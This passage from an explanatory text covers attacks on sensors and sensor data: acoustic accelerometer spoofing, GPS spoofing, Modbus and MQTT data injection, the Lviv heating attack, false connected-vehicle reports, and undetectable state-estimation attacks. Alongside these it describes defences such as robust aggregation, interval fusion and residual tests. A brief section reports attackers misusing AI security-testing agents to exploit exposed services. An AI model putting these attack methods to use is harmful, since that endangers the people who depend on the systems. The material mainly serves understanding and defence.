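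**Aliasing** arises in the analog-to-digital converter, which looks at the voltage only at intervals. A converter that takes *f*ₛ samples a second can represent frequencies up to half of *f*ₛ. A faster signal of frequency *f* appears in the data at a lower frequency:

*f*ₐ = |*f* − *k* *f*ₛ|, where *k* is *f* ÷ *f*ₛ rounded to the nearest whole number

Suppose a motion sensor takes 400 samples a second and sound makes its internal mass swing 2,801 times a second. Then *f* ÷ *f*ₛ is 7.0025, *k* is 7, and the false frequency is |2,801 − 2,800| = 1 Hz. Between samples, the mass completes seven full swings and a four-hundredth of another. The samples show only that extra fraction, which adds up to one swing per second.

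| Time (seconds) | Swings completed | Reading (1 = full displacement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.25 | 700.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1,400.5 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 2,100.75 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 2,801 | +1 |

The software receives readings of a smooth rocking movement, once a second, from a device lying still on a table. If the sound were at exactly 2,800 Hz, every sample would fall at the same point in the vibration and the reading would be constant. The samples are identical to those of a real 1 Hz movement, so no later calculation can distinguish them, and a filter has to remove the fast signal before the conversion. Real filters weaken such signals without removing them entirely, so a strong enough signal still reaches the converter.

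### Sound against accelerometers

*WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) investigated whether an attacker could use sound to make an accelerometer output values of the attacker's choice. Earlier research had used sound to disable gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Accelerometers are chips that measure changes in motion in phones, fitness trackers, cars and medical implants. Inside each chip, a tiny mass hangs on springs, and the chip calculates acceleration from how far the mass moves.

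They began with a model in which the measured acceleration is the true acceleration plus a wave at the frequency of the sound:

*ŝ*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *A*₁*A*₀ cos(2π*F*ₐ*t* + φ)

*A*₀ is the strength of the sound, *F*ₐ its frequency and φ its phase. *A*₁ describes how much of the sound's force reaches the mass, and it is greatest at resonance. To test the model, the researchers put an accelerometer on a platform vibrating 70 times a second and hung a loudspeaker 10 cm above it, so that the speaker could not shake the platform directly. They switched a tone at the chip's resonant frequency on and off. The accelerometer's output was the sum of the real vibration and the false one, as the model predicted.

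Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. In 15 models (75%), the filter let enough of the resonant signal through to the converter for aliasing to produce a false, fluctuating reading, which they call output biasing. In 13 models (65%), the amplifier clipped the signal unevenly and produced a steady false acceleration, which they call output control. A well-designed amplifier and filter would have removed the interference in both cases, but fixing one does not fix the other.

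The researchers also demonstrated the attack on complete products. They used a $5 speaker to make a Fitbit fitness tracker count 3,000 false steps an hour. They also played a specially made music file through a smartphone's own speaker. The sound made the phone's accelerometer give false readings, which an app then used to steer a toy car. An attacker who could get the owner to open such a file would not need to be near the phone.

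The twenty models were not a random sample of the accelerometers in use, and manufacturers have had nearly a decade to improve their designs, so the percentages are not reliable estimates of today's rates. The attacker also has to prepare. Trippel and colleagues assume the attacker can identify the chip inside the target and experiment on another copy of the same device.

Trippel and colleagues also devised two software remedies that change when the samples are taken. The first samples at slightly random moments, which breaks the regular pattern that aliasing depends on and turns the false movement into noise. The second takes samples in pairs, half a resonant cycle apart. The false signal is positive in one sample and equally negative in the other, so averaging the two cancels it. Real movement barely changes in so short a time, so it remains in the average. Both remedies counter output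 biasing, but they don't help once the amplifier has turned the vibration into a steady voltage, because the timing of the samples then makes no difference to the reading.

### False satellite positions

A satellite positioning receiver calculates its location by timing satellite signals. Each satellite of GPS, or of its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts, broadcasts its position and the exact time of transmission. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With signals from four satellites, it can calculate its latitude, longitude, height and the error of its own clock. The calculation is very sensitive to timing errors, since a signal that arrives one microsecond late makes its satellite appear 300 metres further away.

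The satellites are about 20,000 km up, and their signals are so faint at the ground that a nearby transmitter's signal can easily be stronger. Jamming means transmitting noise on the same frequency, so that the receiver can no longer pick out the satellites and stops giving a position. Spoofing means transmitting imitation satellite signals. If the receiver follows them, it calculates a position, a time or both from false travel times, and its display may look normal. An attacker can shift the receiver's clock without changing its position by delaying all the imitation signals equally, or move the position by delaying them by different amounts.

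This attack is closer to the hairdryer than to WALNUT, because the false signal has the form and frequency that the receiver was built to accept. A better amplifier or filter would not exclude it. Digital signatures help somewhat by preventing an attacker from inventing messages, and Galileo, the European system, introduced them for its public navigation messages in 2025. However, the receiver calculates its position from when messages arrive, so an attacker can still make the position wrong by recording genuine messages and rebroadcasting them, which delays them but leaves their signatures intact.

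Ships broadcast their positions to one another, and these broadcasts can help an observer tell jamming from spoofing. A ship that stops reporting its position may have been jammed, whereas one that reports being several kilometres inland has calculated a false position, which suggests spoofing.

A crew that loses its satellite position knows it and can switch to radar, radio beacons or inertial navigation, which tracks movement using the vehicle's own motion sensors. A crew with a false position may not know it needs to switch. Carrying two or three satellite receivers offers little protection, because one transmitter affects every receiver within range. In the voting calculation, almost all of the failures would be common-cause failures.

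### How practical the attacks are

Most out-of-band attacks have taken place only in laboratories. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to assume conditions that favour the attacker. They therefore scored the published attacks on range, cost, equipment size and the knowledge needed. The table gives their main results for attacks that disable or deceive a sensor.

| Attack | Range in experiments | Equipment | Main difficulty |
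|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound on microphones | Up to about 20 m | Mostly cheap and portable | Longer range needs bulkier equipment |
| Sound on motion and other non-acoustic sensors | Up to 7.7 m | Speaker, usually with an audio amplifier | Finding the resonant frequency |
| Laser on light sensors and cameras | Over 10 m | Under $100 in the cheapest cases | Keeping the beam on target; it blinds but does not deceive |
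| Laser on microphones | Up to 25 m | Typically $1,000 to $5,000 | Needs a tripod or similar fixed mount at long range |
| Radio waves on wiring and circuits | Often 10 cm or less, occasionally over 5 m | Often over $10,000 and bulky | Finding the right frequency and aiming precisely |
| Interference sent along a power cable | From a few metres to over 10 m | From under $1,000 to over $10,000 | Reaching a cable connected to the target |

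Radio attacks are the least practical. They work on the widest variety of sensors, since every sensor contains conductors, but most need expensive equipment within arm's reach of the target. An attacker who can get within 10 cm of a thermometer could warm it instead. One radio attack in the survey reached more than 10 metres, but its equipment cost over $10,000 and required a fixed installation. Someone who wants to spoil the milk in the cold store could more easily prop the door open.

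Distance matters more when the target is moving or behind a fence, and a laser or loudspeaker may then be the only way to reach it. The attacker also needs to know whether the attack is working. Most of the research assumes that the attacker cannot see the sensor's output and must judge from indirect signs, such as an indicator light or the device's behavior. This was not a problem at Charles de Gaulle, where the station's readings were public and weather enthusiasts were following them online.

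Attacks may well become cheaper. Xiao and colleagues point out that many experiments use laboratory instruments with far more functions than the attack requires, and that more directional transmitters would extend the range without more power. They also identify parts that nobody has yet tried to attack with sound, including the microscopic oscillators that keep time in some sensors. Heat is less promising against sensors that do not measure it, because it is hard to send over a distance and changes temperature slowly.

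Buyers have few ways to find out which sensors are vulnerable. Manufacturers mostly test a sensor's accuracy with the signals it is meant to receive. Tests for electromagnetic interference cover limited frequency ranges, and datasheets do not usually list responses to sound, light or radio waves outside the intended use. Even a sensor that passed such tests on the bench might behave differently once installed. System developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors mounted at certain points on a circuit board gave inaccurate measurements because the board had its own resonant frequencies.

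## What can happen to a reading after it leaves the sensor?

A reading that is correct when it leaves the sensor can be false when it reaches the decision software. In the cold store, an attacker with access to the thermometer's firmware, the radio link, the gateway or the cloud database may be able to change, forge or block readings, or replay them, which means sending old, genuine readings again as if they were current. Researchers call it false data injection when someone replaces or alters readings so that the system computes a wrong estimate of real conditions. Unlike most attacks with heat, sound or light, attacks on the data often don't require the attacker to get near the sensor, and they can affect many sensors at once.

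### From the firmware to the cloud

The thermometer's firmware turns 16 millivolts into 6 °C by subtracting a stored constant of 10. If an attacker changes that constant to 13, the same voltage becomes 3 °C. Every later reading is 3 degrees too low, but the thermometer still signs each one with its genuine key. The attacker may get in through the update function, which manufacturers need to repair faults. If the device accepts old versions of its firmware, the attacker can also reinstall one with a known weakness.

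An attacker may be able to place a computer between the thermometer and the gateway on the local network. If the messages are neither encrypted nor signed, that computer can change 6 °C to 3 °C or send its own messages under the thermometer's name. Encryption alone does not stop a replay, in which the attacker records messages on a quiet night and sends them again while the door is open. To detect this, the receiver must check a time or counter in each message. A test for stuck values would not detect the replay, because the recorded readings have the natural jitter of a working thermometer.

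Blocking the thermometer's radio takes the least skill, and it can mislead the system without any forged data. To save power, some battery-powered devices send a message only when the temperature changes. If an attacker blocks those messages, the last entry in the database stays at 3 °C, and the lack of new messages looks normal.

A gateway usually decrypts the messages it receives and encrypts them again before sending them to the cloud. Whoever controls the gateway can therefore alter the readings of all four thermometers by the same amount, and comparing the readings would not reveal the change. In the cloud, an attacker with a stolen password could edit the stored readings, swap two device names or raise the limit in the rule from 5 to 15 °C. With the higher limit, the compressor would not start even though every reading is correct. The password of an employee at the thermometer vendor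 might give access to the accounts of all its customers.

### Modbus and MQTT

How easily an attacker can do these things on a network depends largely on the protocol, the set of rules by which devices exchange messages. Modicon designed the Modbus protocol in 1979 for its programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that read sensors and control machinery. Factories, power systems and buildings now use it widely. A Modbus device keeps its data in numbered registers, each holding a whole number from 0 to 65,535. Another computer on the network can send it short commands to read registers or write new values into them.

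In its common form, Modbus cannot check who sent a command. (A later version adds certificates and encryption, but older equipment does not support it.) Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* that an attacker who can reach a Modbus controller may forge or replay control messages. For example, the cold store's refrigeration controller might store temperatures in tenths of a degree, with 6.0 °C held in a register as 60. Anyone who can reach the controller could change that value to 30, which means 3.0 °C. If the controller refreshes the register from its probe every second, the false value soon disappears unless the attacker keeps writing it. A calibration constant or a set point is a better target because nothing overwrites it.

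The same commands can operate machinery directly. *ICSLure* (2025) describes a decoy industrial network for studying attackers. In a test of the network, Modbus commands switched a controller's outputs and caused a connected turbine to fail.

MQTT, a protocol for small messages common in home and building devices, sends messages through a central program called the broker. A thermometer publishes its reading to the broker under a topic such as "coldstore/rack2/temperature", and the broker passes it on to every program that has subscribed to that topic. The broker can require passwords and encrypted connections and can restrict each device to its own topics. These protections are optional, so an MQTT system can be well protected or unprotected, depending on how someone configured the broker.

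If a broker accepts connections from anyone, a stranger can subscribe to every topic, learn the normal values and then publish 3 °C under the thermometer's topic. By default, the subscribing program receives the topic and the value but not the sender's identity. A publisher can also have the broker keep its latest message and send it to programs that connect later, so one forged message can remain in use after the attacker has left. If two devices connect with the same identifier, the broker disconnects the first, so an attacker can cut off the real thermometer by using its identifier. Giving all devices one shared password keeps strangers out, but a compromised light bulb could still publish temperatures.

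### The attack on heating in Lviv

In January 2024, attackers cut off heating in part of Lviv, in western Ukraine, during freezing weather. The fullest account is *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), from the US industrial security company Dragos. According to this report, the attackers possibly got in on 17 April 2023 through an unidentified weakness in an internet-facing router. Later that month they installed a program that gave them continuing access. They collected login credentials in November and December, and attacked late in the evening of 22 January.

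The router, four management servers and the heating controllers were on a network without adequate separation between its parts. Adequate separation could, for example, have allowed only one designated computer to send commands to the controllers. Without it, the attackers could send Modbus commands to the controllers directly from their own machines. They also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the utility used, so its staff could no longer see what the controllers were doing.

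The FrostyGoop attackers made the controllers report false measurements and did not try to destroy the equipment. According to SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City's Residents Without Heating*, the controllers reported cold water as hot. In a later summary, Dragos explains that the Modbus commands changed values stored in the controllers and the heating then failed to switch on. The system therefore responded correctly to a false temperature, and the pumps sent cold water to people's homes. Graham and colleagues report that the utility supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days.

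Sources other than Dragos confirm the attack and the outage. UNN's *A residential area in Lviv was left without heating* quotes a statement from the utility at the time blaming hackers. Ukraine's security service later confirmed to The Record that hackers had compromised the utility's infrastructure (*FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*). But the published details of the router, the missing separation, the older firmware and the false temperatures all go back to Dragos, which credits them to a cyber centre within the same security service. *FrostyGoop's Zoom-In*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could not confirm that the attackers entered through the router and suggests that they may have entered through exposed industrial devices instead.

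The scale and duration are also less certain than most reports suggest. The security service spoke of 600 "households" rather than buildings, but the city council mentioned 324 individual heating points, which normally serve whole buildings, so Dragos's figure seems more plausible. Dragos and Axios' *A malware strain is threatening critical services* (2024) both describe residents as exposed to subzero temperatures for nearly two days. However, Kraevskaya's *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack* reports the mayor's announcement that heat was back after a malfunction "last night", with hot water 30% restored. The two days may therefore describe the whole repair, and many homes probably had heat again sooner.

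The link between FrostyGoop and Lviv is Dragos's own assessment. Dragos found FrostyGoop, a program that reads and writes Modbus registers, in April 2024, together with a configuration file. The file contained the internet address of an ENCO controller, the make used in Lviv. Unit 42 traced that address to Romania and found that the file contained only commands to read registers. A public malware database had held a copy since October 2023. This suggests that someone had tried the program on a similar controller, but it is not direct evidence of what ran in Lviv. The doubt matters little for defenders, because any program that sent the same ordinary Modbus commands as FrostyGoop would have had the same effect.

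### False reports from devices that the operator does not own

The Lviv attackers had to break into the utility's network, but some systems collect readings from devices owned by the public, and the owners can make these devices send false data without breaking into the operator's systems. Navigation apps, for example, estimate traffic from their users' phones, and researchers have shown that fake phones can create virtual traffic jams. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) describes detecting attacks on these apps as still underexplored.

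Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, investigated how much harm one car could do. They studied I-SIG, a traffic-signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, which had reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions. Cars with the right equipment broadcast their position and speed. A computer at the junction estimates when each car will reach the stop line, then chooses the sequence and length of green lights to minimise total delay. Every message carries a digital signature, which the researchers assumed nobody could forge. Their attacker uses the car's own valid certificate to sign messages in which only the position and speed are false, and can do this while parked at a nearby petrol station.

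They created 873 snapshots of traffic in a simulator. For each, they tried every false arrival that the car could report, which meant 131 arrival times for each of eight signals, or 1,048 options. The most harmful option increased total delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, by 68.1% on average. Without an attack, I-SIG reduces delay to 73.4% of its previous level, so the attack brings it to

0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234

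or 23.4% more than if the city had never installed the system.

One false report made a large difference, even though a junction usually has more than 100 vehicles around it, because the software took a shortcut. The roadside computer has to finish its plan within the shortest green light, about 5 to 7 seconds, and it could safely plan only two stages ahead in that time. In a two-stage plan each signal turns green once, and the software first looks for plans that leave the fewest cars waiting at the end. A single car that falsely reports a very late arrival therefore keeps its light green and delays everyone else. When the researchers let the software plan five stages ahead, the attack added only 11.5% to the delay.

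Another weakness appears while many cars still lack the equipment, a period the department expected to last 25 to 30 years. The software has to estimate how many unequipped cars are waiting, so it takes the last stationary equipped car as the end of the queue and assumes one car for every 6.56 metres up to that point. If the attacker reports being stopped 200 metres back in an empty lane, the software adds about 30 cars that do not exist.

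Chen and colleagues then simulated a real junction, using an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted by hand, and attacked every planning decision. With two-stage planning, total delay rose by 46% to 67%. With five-stage planning and many unequipped cars, it rose by 133% to 193%, because left-turning cars overflowed their short lanes and blocked the others. On one approach, 22% of the cars that arrived during the jam needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. Planning further ahead nearly removed the first weakness but made continuous exploitation of the second far more damaging.

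These results come from simulations in which the attacker knew how the control software worked. In later studies, the attacker lacked this knowledge. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020), the attacker learned to predict I-SIG's decisions by observing 30 hours of simulated traffic. One false vehicle per planning decision then raised total delay by 19%, and up to ten raised it by 23%.

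*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) describes an attack on a learned controller at a simulated junction in Cologne. The attacker could only exaggerate the queue on one of the four roads, by up to 20 vehicles per lane. The table shows the approximate average waiting time.

| Attacker's method | Average wait |
|---|---|
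| No attack | 5 seconds |
| Add a random number of vehicles | 10 seconds |
| Use a model trained to imitate the controller | 15 to 16 seconds |
| Always report the longest queue allowed | 17 seconds |
| Use full knowledge of the controller | 17 seconds |

An attacker who always reported the longest queue, knowing nothing about the controller, did as much harm as one with full knowledge of it. Keeping the controller's design secret would therefore have given little protection. The imitation model did let the attacker choose between causing general delay and shortening the wait on its own road. Saleh and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the combined report for a road or can invent several vehicles. They do not claim that one authenticated car could pass for 20.

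Signatures cannot expose these false reports, so the operator needs its own measurement, such as a camera at the junction. Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, simulated such a check against both of Chen and colleagues' attacks. The check caught at least 95% of the attacks, with false alarms in up to 7% of cases. Traffic cameras work to about 100 metres, but cars can report from 300 metres or more. Beyond the cameras' range, the check relies on a model of how drivers normally follow one another.

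### What counts of exposed devices measure

An attacker must reach a Modbus device before sending it commands. Many of these devices are directly accessible from the internet, and search services such as Shodan and Censys find them by contacting addresses worldwide and recording the replies. Rodda and Mavroudis used Shodan to search for 15 industrial protocols. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) used Censys data for 17 protocols and counted only addresses that completed an exchange in one of them. Dragos and Unit 42 published counts for Modbus alone.

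| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues, July 2024 | Modbus devices | Over 46,000 |
| Unit 42, September to October 2024 | Modbus devices | 1,088,175 |
| Mladenov and colleagues, 2024 to 2025 | Addresses using any of 17 protocols | About 150,000 |
| Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025 | Devices using any of 15 protocols | 68,243 |

The two Modbus counts differ by a factor of about 24, far more than growth over a few months could explain. Even for ENCO controllers alone, Dragos' *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Impact on OT Systems* (2024) gives about 100 exposed devices, while Unit 42 found 32 addresses. Much of the difference probably comes from how the devices were counted. Modbus normally uses network port 502, a numbered entrance to a computer, but other software can use that port too. Mladenov and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found 270,283 addresses by checking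 for open ports, but only 106,382 of them appeared to be industrial systems when researchers examined their replies. A month-long count may also include one device several times if its address changes.

Some of the apparent controllers are decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Mladenov and colleagues classed about 15% of their addresses as probable decoys in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. For some protocols the share was as high as 92%. If 15% to 25% of 150,000 addresses are decoys, about 112,000 to 128,000 are real systems. The true number could be lower, because good decoys may escape detection. It could also be higher, because Rodda and Mavroudis note that their search could miss devices that use unusual ports or give uninformative replies.

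Even a perfect count of exposed devices would not show how dangerous they are, because it would not record whether a controller runs a city's heating or a garden fountain, whether it accepts commands to change its registers, or whether anyone has attacked it. It would also omit devices that an attacker can reach only by first entering a private network, as Dragos believes happened in Lviv. Neither of the two large surveys covers MQTT, so their totals don't measure how many brokers are exposed. A count of brokers would also need to separate those that require a password from those that don't.

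The surveys establish that tens of thousands of industrial devices respond to requests from unknown senders, and that many of these devices are old. Rodda and Mavroudis found devices whose replies revealed outdated firmware with critical weaknesses that had been public for years. They suggest that owners put off updates because updating interrupts operations.

### AI-assisted attacks

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers were using AI agents built for authorised security testing to find and exploit services exposed to the internet. They ran these agents on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Some organisations lost services, and others had their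 systems breached. The NCSC found that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, although the weaknesses and tools were not new.

The agency's head, Richard Horne, made a similar point about its annual report in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. He attributes the danger to weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* adds that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes: public-facing applications, phishing, misused accounts or remote-access services.

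These figures cover all kinds of computer systems, so they do not show how many of the attacks reached sensors or controllers. However, Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports that the NCSC has cited the recent manipulation of refrigeration controls in French supermarkets as a warning about connected equipment.

AI is likely to make connected devices easier to attack, because much of the work left to an attacker is searching and reading. Rodda and Mavroudis describe how internet scanners now use machine learning to recognise industrial control screens in screenshots, a task that used to require people or produced many errors. A Modbus controller without authentication accepts commands from anyone who reaches it, so the attacker doesn't need to find a new weakness. The attacker still has to work out what each register means, but an AI agent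 that can read manuals and compare register values could probably make that much faster.

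## How many false readings can a system tolerate in principle?

An attacker who can falsify one reading often cannot falsify all of them, so the harm depends partly on how the software combines false readings with correct ones. Suppose the cold store has five thermometers. Three correctly read 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 °C, and an attacker makes the other two read 20 °C. The mean is about 10.5 °C, far above the true temperature. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 4.2 °C. If the attacker makes a third thermometer read 20 °C, the median rises to 20 °C as well.

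### Means and medians under attack

In a network of *n* sensors, an attacker can shift the mean by δ by adding *n*δ to a single reading. *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Wagner, 2004) gives the example of a building that turns on its air conditioning when the average room temperature passes a limit. An occupant who likes the cold can trigger it by holding a cigarette lighter under one thermometer. Encrypting the messages would not help, because the weakness is the choice of the mean, not how the software computes it.

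Wagner borrows a measure from statistics, the breakdown point, which is the share of readings an attacker can control before being able to move the result as far as they like. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because one false reading is enough however large the network.

| Method of combining readings | What one false reading can do | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or sum | Move the result by any amount | 0 |
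| Maximum | Raise the result by any amount | 0 |
| Minimum | Lower the result by any amount | 0 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest 5% | Move the result slightly | 5% |
| Median | Move the result slightly | 50% |

The daily maximum that settled the Paris weather bets has the same weakness. A count of the thermometers reading above 5 °C is safer, because an attacker who controls two thermometers can change it by at most two.

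When nobody attacks and the readings contain only ordinary random noise, the median's typical error is about 25% larger than the mean's. Another remedy is to keep the mean but limit each reading to a plausible range. If the software treats anything above 10 °C as 10 °C, the mean in the example falls from 10.5 to 6.5 °C, which is still above the store's limit of 5 °C. A narrower range would further reduce how far an attacker could shift the mean, but it would also hide a real rise in temperature.

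As long as fewer than half of the readings are false, the median lies between the lowest and the highest correct reading. This is a weak guarantee if the correct readings differ widely. In a store with warm and cold corners, three correct thermometers might read 2, 4 and 6 °C. Two false readings could put the median at 2 or 6 °C, and neither result would look odd.

### Interval fusion

If a thermometer accurate to within 0.3 °C reads 4.0 °C, the temperature is between 3.7 and 4.3 °C. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, uses such intervals to calculate a range that must contain the true value if at most *f* of the *n* sensors are wrong. At least *n* − *f* of the intervals then contain the true value, so the range runs from the lowest to the highest point that lies in at least *n* − *f* intervals.

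With five thermometers and *f* = 2, the software looks for temperatures that lie in at least three intervals. The correct thermometers give intervals of 3.7 to 4.3, 3.8 to 4.4 and 3.9 to 4.5 °C. The two false readings of 20 °C overlap none of these, so the result is 3.9 to 4.3 °C, and the software can conclude that those two thermometers are wrong. An attacker would do better with two false readings of 4.4 °C, because their intervals overlap the correct ones and the software would not detect them. They would widen the result to 3.9 to 4.5 °C, which still contains the true temperature.

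If fewer than half of the sensors are faulty, the interval that Marzullo's method produces is never wider than the widest interval that any sensor reports. However, a faulty sensor might report an interval too wide to be useful. To guarantee that the result is no wider than some correct sensor's interval, Marzullo requires that fewer than a third of the sensors be faulty, so tolerating one faulty sensor takes at least four sensors in total. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that the result always contains the correct value. Rushby generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, because small changes in the readings cause only small changes in its result.

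Control software often needs a single number. The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm averages the midpoints of the regions where at least *n* − *f* intervals overlap, giving more weight to regions that more intervals share. In the example with two false readings of 4.4 °C, it gives 4.25 °C. Brooks and Iyengar designed it for networks in which every device calculates the result for itself and a faulty device may send different values to different neighbours. In such networks, the algorithm tolerates faults in fewer than a third of the devices. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) compares methods of this kind by the largest disagreement that faulty inputs can cause.

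### State estimation and the residual test

Large systems seldom have five sensors on the same quantity. More often they have many sensors on different quantities that physical laws connect, such as the power flows on the lines of an electricity grid. State estimation computes the likely condition of the whole system from all of these imperfect readings. In its linear form, it assumes that

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

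Here *z* is the list of *m* readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown quantities that describe the system (its state), and *e* contains the measurement errors. The matrix *H*, a table of numbers, describes how each reading depends on the state. In a grid, *H* follows from the layout and electrical properties of the lines.

There are usually more readings than unknowns, and because of the errors no state fits all of them exactly. The least-squares estimate is the state that makes the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted readings as small as possible:

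*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

*W* contains a weight for each meter, larger for more precise meters. The residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the readings received and those predicted from the estimated state. The software raises an alarm if the length of the residual, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, exceeds a threshold τ. Operators set τ high enough that ordinary meter errors rarely trigger an alarm.

Suppose two lines carry flows of 10 and 20, each with its own meter, and a third meter measures their sum. All three meters are equally precise, and the threshold is 1.

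| Readings | Estimated flows | Length of residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 10 and 20 | 0 | No |
| 10, 25, 30 | 8.3 and 23.3 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 10, 25, 35 | 10 and 25 | 0 | No |

An attacker who changes only the second reading, from 20 to 25, sets off an alarm because 10 and 25 do not add up to 30. If the attacker also changes the sum from 30 to 35, the readings add up and the software accepts the false reading of 25.

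Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works against the residual test in any linear system. The attacker adds a list of changes *a* to the readings, chosen so that *a* = *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*. The new estimate is

*x̂*′ = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

because (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹ cancels *H*ᵀ*WH*. The new residual is

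(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the same as the old one. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass it too, however large *c* is. In the example, *c* is (0, 5) and *Hc* is (0, 5, 5).

These false readings are exactly what the meters would have delivered if the state had been *x* + *c*, so no test can detect them without outside knowledge, such as how much power a town normally draws at night.

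The attacker cannot change the readings of meters they do not control, so *Hc* must be zero at each of those meters. If the attacker controls *k* of the *m* meters, this gives *m* − *k* equations in *n* unknowns. These equations have a non-zero solution whenever there are fewer equations than unknowns, that is, when *k* > *m* − *n*. With three meters and two flows, any two meters are enough. An attacker with too few meters can still exploit the threshold's tolerance. In the example, changing the second reading alone by up to 1.7 causes no alarm and shifts the estimated flow by up to about 1.2.

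### How many meters an attacker needs

Liu and colleagues simulated these attacks on five standard power grid models with 9 to 300 buses (points where lines meet). The largest model has 1,122 meters and 300 unknowns, so the formula guarantees success only to an attacker who controls more than 822 meters. But an attacker who can choose which meters to change needs far fewer.

| Attacker's aim in the 300-bus model | Meters needed, out of 1,122 |
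|---|---|
| Any undetected error, with a free choice of meters | 4 |
| A chosen error in one chosen unknown | At most 27 |
| The same, leaving all other unknowns unchanged | Fewer than 40, typically about 10 |
| Chosen errors in ten unknowns | About 55 to 140 |
| Any undetected error, using meters picked at random | About 340 for a 60% chance |

Four meters were enough for the attacker in all five models. Each unknown affects only the meters near it, so most entries of *H* are zero, and the attacker can pick the unknown that affects the fewest meters. Finding four suitable meters in the largest model took an ordinary computer about a tenth of a second.

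The practical obstacles are greater than the mathematical ones. To calculate *Hc*, the attacker must know the current layout of the grid, which changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures. Normally only the control centres have this information. The attacker must also change the readings of the right meters, many of which are in protected substations, or alter the data before the control centre uses them. Even then, experienced staff may notice something odd. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2011 that the attacks posed no immediate threat to power grids. Access is easier where many readings pass through one gateway or server.

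By the same counting argument, an operator who wants to rule out undetectable changes must secure at least as many meters as there are unknowns, which is 300 of the 1,122 meters in the largest model. The secured meters must also be enough to determine the whole state.

### Why half the sensors is the limit

Detecting a false reading is easier than correcting it. When the attacker in the three-meter example changes only the second reading, the estimate differs from all three readings by the same amount, 1.67, so the software can detect an error but can't identify which meter to ignore.

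Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out exactly when software can recover the true state. They considered linear systems that change over time:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, *C* has the same role as *H* above, and *e*(*t*) now contains the attacker's changes. The attacker can alter the readings of up to *q* of the *p* sensors by any amount. The affected sensors stay the same over time, but their identities are unknown. Readings from several moments can help, because a sensor that reveals only part of the state at first may reveal more as the state changes. Beyond *n* moments, more readings do not increase the number of false sensors the software can tolerate.

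Recovery is always possible if and only if any two different starting states produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. If *v* is the difference between the two states, this means that for every non-zero *v*, more than 2*q* sensors must have a non-zero entry in at least one of *Cv*, *CAv*, *CA*²*v* and so on.

To see why 2*q* sensors are not enough, suppose that states *a* and *b* produce different readings on only 2*q* sensors, and divide these into two groups of *q*. If the true state is *a*, the attacker can make the first group report what it would in state *b*. If the true state is *b*, the attacker can make the second group report what it would in state *a*. In both cases the software receives the same data, with the first group's readings matching *b*, the second group's matching *a*, and the remaining sensors' matching both, so no method can tell the two states apart. But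 if the states differ on more than 2*q* sensors, more than *q* correct sensors contradict the wrong state. Since at most *q* sensors can be false, the software can rule that state out.

A system with *p* sensors can tolerate *q* false readings only if *q* is less than half of *p*. If two of four thermometers are wrong, for example, the readings might be 3, 3, 6 and 6 °C, and no calculation could show which pair is right.

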